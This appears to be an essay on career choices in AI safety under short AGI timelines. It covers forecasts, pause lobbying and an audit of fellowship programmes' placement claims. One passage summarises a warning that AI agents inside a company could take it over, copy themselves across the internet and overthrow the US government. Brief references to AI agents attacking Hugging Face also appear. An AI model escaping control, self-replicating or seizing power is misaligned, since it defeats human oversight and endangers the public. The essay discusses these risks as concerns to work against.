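The advice was to plan year by year and to do only what had to happen before AGI, because AGI could do the rest. Anyone doing one thing to prepare for another should consider trying the second now. For example, someone planning to spend a year at an ordinary machine-learning company just to impress an AI company might apply to the AI company straight away. Jurkovic also expected the American government to take tight control of the AI companies in late 2026, so would-be researchers should stay out of debt and avoid drugs in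 order to pass a security check.

The technical part of this forecast has been fairly accurate. Jurkovic expected AI agents to handle coding tasks of several days by the end of 2026. In July, Wiblin reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the best models often completed tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours. The political part, which people relied on when they changed their lives to suit a security check, has done badly. The government has not locked the companies down, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November.

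In February 2026 Jurkovic moved the median forecast for AGI to the end of 2029, explaining that the predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish and that AI had affected the world less than expected. By 17 November, according to a further note on *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, the median was back to about the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. A student who started a two-year master's degree that autumn because of the February revision would have heard in the first term that AGI was now likely to arrive before graduation.

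Jurkovic still endorsed the recommendations after moving the expected arrival of advanced AI to 2029. That is plausible, because applying early for the job one really wants makes sense under many forecasts. Whether to pursue a degree depends much more on the date, since most of a degree's value comes at the end.

One reader of the 2024 post asked whether the outcome was already settled if AGI was so close. The reader thought one person could shift the odds of extinction by 0.1 per cent at most, and considered that meaningless. Jurkovic replied that research and policy could still benefit from more people, and that the problem is more neglected if AGI is close. An even better answer is that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the reader's own figure, would save eight million lives on average.

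### Where the forecasts stand

Jurkovic returned to 2027 mainly because of a report that METR, the testing organisation, published in early November on how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR found that the company's progress had accelerated. Anthropic's staff had also estimated in informal emoji polls how much the latest model sped up their own work, and by October they were reporting a 12-fold speedup. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*.

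The AI Futures Project quickly used METR's findings to predict that AI would surpass people at AI research in 2027. Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, gave a long interview about what might follow. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises his warning that AI agents inside a company could take it over, spread billions of copies of themselves through the internet and overthrow the American government, plausibly within 6 to 12 months. Christiano stressed that the timing was highly uncertain.

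*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes Christiano's estimate for superintelligence. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) compares the views of Kokotajlo and a more sceptical researcher, Ege Erdil.

| Forecaster | What they forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI matches or exceeds top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027 | 35–65% |
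| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, if development continues as it is | About one in three |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | The same | About 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, assuming it comes this century | Median 2050 |
| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |

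The institute's panel answered before the attack on Hugging Face, the solution of a Millennium Prize problem and METR's report, so some of its members would probably give earlier dates now. The panel also used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to beat very good professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. But new evidence can't explain the whole gap, because Erdil knew about all three developments and still has a median of 2040 for full automation.

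Tadepalli at first largely confirmed METR's findings but later came to think that people were overreacting. METR studied the automation of AI research, whereas sceptics mostly doubt that an AI that excels at research would go on to master other kinds of work, because it might lack the data it needs. Anthropic may also have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would speed up progress even if AI helped less than it seems.

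Tadepalli also finds the reported gains in speed implausible. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40 per cent of the team's staff to keep the latest AI instead of an older model. That implies the latest AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast. This survey is more convincing than the emoji polls because respondents had to say what they would sacrifice, but it covers a different company.

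Mowshowitz's forecast falls in between. He thinks AI that can fully automate AI research is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027, but unless there is an effort to slow it down, he would be surprised if it hadn't arrived by the end of 2028. In July, Wiblin thought automation in 2028 was plausible, with a real chance of a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s. Forecasters still disagree on two of the questions he left open. One, which nobody outside the companies can answer, is how much training on coding, where a computer can check the answers, improves AI at messy work such as running a café. The other is whether automated researchers would have to wait for scarce chips to run their experiments.

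### A plan for the next twelve months

Jurkovic accepts the early dates and puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. In that case, AI would greatly speed up AI research during 2027. If the leading company fails to solve alignment during that time, there is a substantial chance that only a pause or a drastic slowdown in the next 6 to 12 months would prevent a catastrophe.

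Jurkovic thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are working on plans unlikely to pay off that soon, and should switch to one of three strategies. They could persuade AI companies to slow down without waiting for a government. They could lobby California for a law or executive order forcing the companies to slow down. Or they could lobby Congress and the Trump administration, if an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack happens in the next six months.

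In this plan, technical people outside the companies would measure how fast AI is improving and how companies use their computing power. These measurements would help anyone trying to enforce a pause. The outsiders would also investigate incidents that happen inside the companies. Jurkovic wants company staff to cooperate with them. Some people should also keep working on alignment, in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway.

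Each kind of lobbying has drawn objections. Hashim and colleagues quote the journalist Kelsey Piper, who thinks some people in the Bay Area have wrongly given up on legislation and that relying on companies to slow themselves down is "a terrible plan". They also quote a report that anxious Anthropic employees had asked whether the company should stop training better models. Dario Amodei, who heads the company, rejected the idea and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists.

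California looks more promising. Jurkovic counted about 15 people working full-time on AI safety legislation in the state, so one newcomer would add almost 7 per cent. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, found that Californian laws ordinarily take effect the following January. A result within a year would need a two-thirds vote for an urgent bill, a measure attached to the budget, an executive order or emergency powers. But two days after that overview, a report for the governor recommended giving the state the power to cap AI self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to start work on the recommendations with the legislature in January. Hashim and colleagues therefore think the states are the most likely to act fast, though they also put the chance of a federal law well above zero.

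Early dates favour quick projects, but this effect is easy to exaggerate. Suppose a project is worth nothing if superintelligence arrives before it finishes. With Christiano's chance of one in three in each year, a three-year project has to be 2.25 times as valuable as a one-year project to match it. With Erdil's 20 per cent over two years, the figure is only 1.25. Some long projects are at least 2.25 times as valuable, for example if three years of building trust with legislators could win a much stronger law than a hurried campaign.

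In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues that people trying to reduce existential risk already put too much into plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years. If everyone followed Jurkovic's advice and superintelligence then did not arrive, the field would have neglected work it needed for the 2030s. Someone who takes a year's leave to lobby and can go back afterwards risks less than someone who closes an organisation that took five years to build.

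### If the world carries on

*Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, June 2025) proposed that if the situation in 2028 felt much as it had in 2025, the community should reconsider its whole approach and seriously question its focus on doom. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's advance instruction to sell if a price falls too far.

Valentine argues on practical grounds that frightening people into action makes sense when a house is on fire and everyone has to get out at once, but not when it is sinking slowly into quicksand. People can't stay terrified for decades without becoming exhausted, and frightened people treat each other badly. Valentine had seen deceit and contempt for outsiders that seemed to come from this strategy, and wanted people to start describing a future they would like instead.

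Valentine also suggests, more tentatively, that people may express old, unexamined pain as beliefs about the end of the world, so that when one warning fails, they turn to another. This might be true of some people, but it is almost impossible to test. As *Consider chilling out in 2028* acknowledges, the danger can be real even if some people talk about it for the wrong reasons.

The first commenter to reply objected to 2028 as the date to reconsider. Most people the commenter knew with fairly short timelines thought advanced AI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037, so its absence in 2028 would match their predictions. The commenter thought it would be better to reconsider when companies could no longer speed up AI development simply by spending more.

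That was a good objection in 2025, but the new forecasts have weakened it. Suppose someone gives equal weight to two forecasters, one who sees a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence by January 2028 and one who sees a 3 per cent chance. If it hasn't arrived by then, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the weight on the first forecaster should fall from 50 to 34 per cent. That would be a reason to change some plans, but hardly a reason to stop worrying. Valentine's condition already looks hard to meet, since in June 2025 AI agents hadn't yet attacked another company and American elections weren't yet being fought over AI.

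In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), Mowshowitz gave more personal advice. He thought AGI would very likely wipe out everything of value if people built it reasonably soon, but he still told readers to keep preparing for a normal life by saving for retirement, having children if they want them, and avoiding large debts other than a mortgage. He reasoned that they would need the money if the world carried on, and that being unprepared would make them anxious in the meantime.

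Mowshowitz argues against debt, for example, because someone who borrows money due in 2033 and spends it on the assumption that nobody will collect is in serious trouble if the world is still there. Savings are useful in several futures, and an American who suddenly needs the money to respond to an emergency can empty a retirement account early for a 10 per cent penalty plus tax. Mowshowitz suggests doing a few cherished things sooner, but thinks that living as if there were no tomorrow feels empty within a year or so.

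This advice is compatible with much of Jurkovic's. A person can spend 2027 lobbying in Sacramento without cashing in a pension, and Jurkovic also warned readers in 2024 not to ruin their health by overworking. Mowshowitz applied the same principle to public strategy in November 2026. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes there will be time after 2027, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and offers no fallback.

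### Choosing without being able to judge the forecasts

The physics teacher can't tell whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is right, and asking forecasters to bet on their dates won't settle it. A commenter offered Jurkovic a bet on whether superintelligence would arrive by the middle of 2029. Jurkovic declined for the time being, partly because the winner might not be alive to collect, or the money might be worthless. Someone who believed the forecast could reasonably decline for these reasons, so the teacher can infer little from the refusal about how confident Jurkovic was.

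It is more useful to look for a plan that does well under both forecasts. Suppose the teacher could take a one-year course that raised their later contribution to two units a year. They would then contribute 4.1 units under the early forecast, more than with either the job or the doctorate, and 38 under the late one, more than four-fifths of what they would with the doctorate. This assumes the course is that good, but the first year of training often teaches more than the fifth. Fellowships, trial projects and jobs with a good mentor can also teach a lot in a short time.

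The teacher should also avoid changing plans with every new forecast. Jurkovic's median moved back by two years and then forward by two years within twelve months, and many jobs take longer than that to learn. Reviewing the plan once or twice a year would be more sensible, with extra reviews only after an event the teacher has written down in advance, such as METR reporting that AI can do AI research without people.

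If the teacher already has a doctoral place, the university may agree to hold it for a year. The teacher could then take the job and decide again at the end of 2027. If the late forecast is right, the delay would reduce the total only from 46 units to 45. If the early one is right, the teacher would have spent what might be the most important year working instead of studying.

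## What happens to people who follow the advice

The physics teacher's plans all depend on getting a place on a course, a fellowship or a job. Thousands of other people now want the same things, and the field is still small.

### The size of the field

One estimate from September 2025 is that about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other work. The person who made it searched for AI safety organisations, partly with Google's Gemini, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The same person's total for 2022 was 400, which implies growth of about 40 per cent a year, although a curve fitted to the number of technical researchers since 2010 rises by only 21 per cent a year.

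The count has errors in both directions. It lists ten people at a Berkeley research centre where an insider counts about 18, and 25 at a Cambridge centre where perhaps a quarter of the work is relevant. It counts one organisation twice and omits many Chinese groups, as well as safety researchers in ordinary university departments. The total of 1,100 is therefore roughly the number of people at organisations known for AI safety, and the number doing such work is probably higher.

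### Getting a place

The mentoring programme MATS had 2,203 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, a language model removed about a tenth of them in a first screen. Language models then graded the rest, and only 804 people reached the stage of applying to particular mentors. MATS made offers to 5.7 per cent of applicants, 126 in all, compared with the third it had accepted four years earlier.

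Other selective programmes are no easier to get into. Pivotal's research fellowship usually accepts around 3 per cent of applicants. A LessWrong estimate cited by cleverhack puts the acceptance rate at about 20 per cent for part-time remote programmes, but only 1.6 per cent for Anthropic's fellowship, which drew more than 2,000 applications.

A serious application also takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on a MATS application, including 13 on forms for particular mentors and three on a work test, and getting no offer. If every programme took that long and accepted 5.7 per cent of applicants, an average applicant would need 12 applications, or 264 hours, for an even chance of at least one offer. Later applications should take less time, since yeedrag recommends reusing polished answers. But someone rejected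 by one programme is more likely to be rejected by others, so the odds may be worse.

A narrow rejection is weak evidence of a person's ability. MATS (2026) compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave the people they supervised. The applications explained 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in, but not how well they did afterwards. These figures probably understate how informative applications are, because mentors rated only people who had already been selected.

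About a quarter of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to its paper *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Returning applicants did better than first-timers, mostly because they got through the early stages more often. They may have improved, or people who came close last time may be more likely to reapply.

### What alumni do next

Most published results on AI safety talent programmes come from the programmes themselves. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 of them in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

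| Programme | What it claims about alumni | What Thomas-Walters found behind the claim |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months | No definition, denominator or method |
| LASR Labs | 90% have gone on to work in AI safety or security | The figure appears only in recruitment posts |
| Talos Fellowship | 70%, or 58 of 83 | The figure appears only in a donation appeal |
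| MATS | 78% of those surveyed in 2024 work on alignment | A survey that 46% of alumni answered |

MATS publishes more data than most programmes, which makes its figures easier to criticise. Its figure of 78 per cent of alumni working on alignment comes from 72 respondents, and 29 points of it are people doing independent research. About 85 alumni didn't answer, so the true share could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of them worked on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them did.

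Five months after an extension to its spring 2024 programme, MATS found that 61 per cent of participants were working full-time on AI safety. But only 6 per cent had jobs at technical safety organisations, while a third were doing independent research and 17 per cent had not found employment.

It would be hard for programmes across the field to place about 80 per cent of their fellows. Fellowships are expected to produce about 2,000 safety researchers in 2026. If 80 per cent of them found work in AI safety, that would be 1,600 people, more than the whole field in the 2025 count. Growth of 40 per cent a year would create only about 440 jobs. People leaving the field will open up some more, some fellows will return to a doctorate, and about one in ten will take another fellowship. Even so, either the field has grown much faster than that since 2025 or most programmes place a far smaller share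 of their fellows than MATS says it does.

### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a programme takes 100 people and 80 of them find work in AI safety, but 60 would have found such work without it. The programme has added 20 people to the field. Thomas-Walters points out that even 20 may be an overestimate, because some employers would otherwise have hired someone equally good. If that is true of half the 20 jobs, the programme has added the equivalent of ten people.

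At an illustrative $40,000 a participant, the programme costs $50,000 for each of the 80 placements, $200,000 for each of the 20, and $400,000 for each of the ten. Coefficient Giving judged many of its careers grants by how many high-impact career changes they could produce for the money, so a programme that counts all 80 can look much better to donors than it is.

Many participants may have entered the field anyway. In MATS's survey, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found another route. Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety courses, said in 2024 that people take such a course because the subject already interests them.

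Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. In the example, getting the other 60 people into work six months sooner would add 30 years of work, which would be especially valuable if AGI arrives soon. Kidd's evidence that MATS speeds people up again comes from alumni's own reports, in which 10 per cent said it had brought forward a publication by more than six months. Kidd also quotes Marius Hobbhahn as saying that Apollo Research wouldn't exist without MATS, and one organisation like that could matter more than dozens of ordinary placements.

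Programmes could get better evidence of their effect by comparing the people they accept with those they nearly accepted. MATS put 63 applicants on the waiting list for its summer 2026 cohort. Suppose that 18 months later 75 per cent of the 126 people with offers work in AI safety, compared with 55 per cent of the waitlisted applicants who never got a place. That 20-point gap would be a reasonable estimate of the programme's effect on borderline applicants. With so few people, though, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way, so Thomas-Walters wants programmes to pool their data.

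A commenter who has worked with the training programme ML4Good objected that this would miss the most important effect. The commenter argued that in a group of 15, the top three may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that nobody on the waiting list resembles them. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, but neither Thomas-Walters nor the commenter has data on this.

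Another commenter wanted MATS to choose by lottery among its best applicants. Kidd resisted, because mentors are volunteers who insist on picking their own fellows, and because every cohort matters when there may be only a few years left. Those are decent arguments against a lottery, but MATS could follow up the people on its waiting list without changing admissions. The audit has already led ML4Good to publish its impact assessment and say it would aim for a comparison group in its next cohort.

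### What 80,000 Hours knows about its readers

80,000 Hours began by counting changes to people's career plans. Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) reports 107 significant changes collected by December 2013, when the organisation covered many causes besides AI.

Recent reviews by 80,000 Hours count placements. 80,000 Hours (2025) knew of 142 people who had found a job or other opportunity through its job board in 2024, and thought the true number might be up to three times higher. For its *Half-year update*, it surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 more placements. At the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, about a fifth of the top candidates had come from the board. Employers also reported more weak applicants from the board than in 2024. Asking employers is better than asking only the people they hired, but some of the board's candidates would have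 seen the same vacancy elsewhere.

Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours ran 491 headhunting searches for employers and learned of 24 placements in which its search had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. It may have learned of more since. In August 2026 it said that roughly half the people eventually hired for roles it searched for had never been in its database.

Even advice from 80,000 Hours is hard to get. In 2024 it received 9,444 applications for one-to-one advice and held 1,317 calls. People rated the calls 6 out of 7 for usefulness on average, but the ratings don't measure whether anyone changed career. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 34 per cent named 80,000 Hours as one of the largest influences on their ability to do good. But someone who had followed its advice, failed to find work and drifted away from effective altruism would probably not have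 taken the survey.

The organisation spent $4.8 million on online adverts and sponsorships over two and a half years, concluded that they weren't attracting promising users cheaply enough, and cut the budget. HIP, a smaller careers adviser, recently removed some career changes from its totals because they had never happened. None of these figures compares people who got advice with similar people who didn't.

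### What the field is short of

Employers say they need more people, yet they reject nearly everyone who applies. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on 25 interviews with applicants, employers and recruiters, describes one job that attracted 670 applications and others that stay empty for months.

A shortage of supervisors best explains why an organisation can have money and good applicants and still be unable to hire. The 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 described many talented juniors and too few senior people to train them. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, and trust a colleague's recommendation over credentials or even publications. BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports much the same from more than ten hiring managers. A review by Weronika Żurek, which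 Thomas-Walters cites, adds experienced operations staff, field-builders and grantmakers to the list of people in short supply.

Employers may be causing some of the shortage themselves. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. A public health specialist commented that several people had called former government employees too rigid for AI safety. Employers have some reason for caution, since one found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials. But if they believe AGI is close, leaving a post empty for eight months is also a large risk.

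In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for researchers outside the AI safety field. They found 403 consultancies that offer machine-learning services and together employ almost 3.3 million people, and used keywords and language models to assess LinkedIn profiles. Their central estimate was 1,121 people with strong research skills, about as many as worked in the whole AI safety field in 2025.

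That number is very uncertain, with an 80 per cent interval from 252 to 3,165. The method wrongly flags about 7 per cent of people who lack the skills. Across 3.3 million employees that would be some 240,000 people, so the total depends heavily on a statistical correction. Without the language models' assessments, the method identified only nine machine-learning researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees.

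The work trial that went with the estimate is better evidence. Eight firms had three days to program a way of making a model forget selected knowledge in stages. Five earned at least a conditional recommendation, and three of those scored over 90 per cent. The firms were a select group, since Schons and colleagues had approached 97 and received 20 applications. Even very competent firms preferred a senior alignment researcher to set the direction. Hiring consultants would therefore add workers to the field but increase the demand for senior researchers, who are already scarce.

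People in AI safety disagree about whether the field is short of money. According to cleverhack, MATS now offers up to 30 experienced researchers a year between $155,000 and $285,000 each to pursue their own agendas. Kidd thinks most kinds of AI safety work, including mass messaging, have about as much funding as they can use, whereas Gates says grassroots campaigns are severely underfunded. Both could be right, because only about 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, and they can't investigate every small group.

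### If AI does the junior work

AI may make the shortage of senior people worse. MATS's interviewees said senior engineers get more out of AI tools than juniors because they notice badly designed code. Juniors tend to accept it, and someone has to rewrite it later. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work and more people who can choose good research questions and judge what AI produces. Researchers have usually learned that judgement by doing junior work, so newcomers may lose the training as well as the jobs.

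These were impressions from late 2025, and John Teichman, who did the interviews, hadn't formally checked how well a similar report from 2024 had held up. If AI surpasses people at AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, the change will come sooner. Schons and colleagues gave their three-day task to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025. Both fell well short of a recommendation, but those models are now far out of date.

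Policy may be a safer choice for the physics teacher. MATS's interviewees said that governance work is largely explaining technical matters to non-experts, which a teacher does every day. They also wanted direct experience of government, which they thought people couldn't get from reading, so an internship in a legislator's office might do more for the teacher than another course on machine learning.

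### The personal cost

A mid-career change can take far more than 22 hours. Most of the applicants interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had put in hundreds of hours, and at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Thirteen people with an average of 15 years' experience called the move the most complicated career change they had made. They had volunteered for interviews about the difficulty, so people who moved easily are probably missing.

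Many applicants never learn why they were rejected. Seven interviewees complained about the lack of feedback, and one held back criticism of an organisation because it was also a reference for their other applications. That seems prudent, because employers in this field rely so much on personal recommendations.

Repeated rejection wears people down, as a commenter on *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* points out, and this belongs in any decision about a long-shot application. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* recommends that every programme send letters with useful next steps, so that dejected applicants don't immediately give up on the field. Alumni surveys can't show how many give up, because they leave out people who were never admitted.

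People who get into the field face other pressures. Kidd says working at MATS feels like a constant "wartime mentality", which resembles the sprinting Karnofsky warned against. Anxiety can also drive people away before they start, as it nearly did with Nanda.

Gordon Seidoh Worley's account of giving up covers 25 years. After deciding at 19 to save the world from superintelligent AI, Worley started a doctorate in mathematics, dropped out, joined a startup and got married. The startup and the marriage failed. In 2013 Worley moved to a rationalist group house in Berkeley, took a job at another startup, and worked on AI risk at night and on weekends. By 2020 Worley found philosophy more interesting than AI safety engineering, and so began a book meant to help people think clearly about AI, finishing it in 2026.

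Worley then had a fourth concussion, in July, and got a bigger role at work, which left little time for anything else. Worley had also come to think that the most useful work was now in policy and politics, and had never been drawn to either. The post describes acceptance more than despair. Worley has given up on saving the world alone, and points out that many people working together saved the ozone layer.

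A survey of placements would probably count Worley as a failure, since Worley's paid jobs were outside the field. It would miss the years of writing about AI, the book, and the calls to representatives that Worley still makes. The first commenter, Vladimir Nesov, gave a different reason to carry on. If nothing one can do matters, giving up doesn't matter either, so one might as well keep taking steps in the right direction. Nesov thought the main choice was whether to do so full time or persistently in the background.
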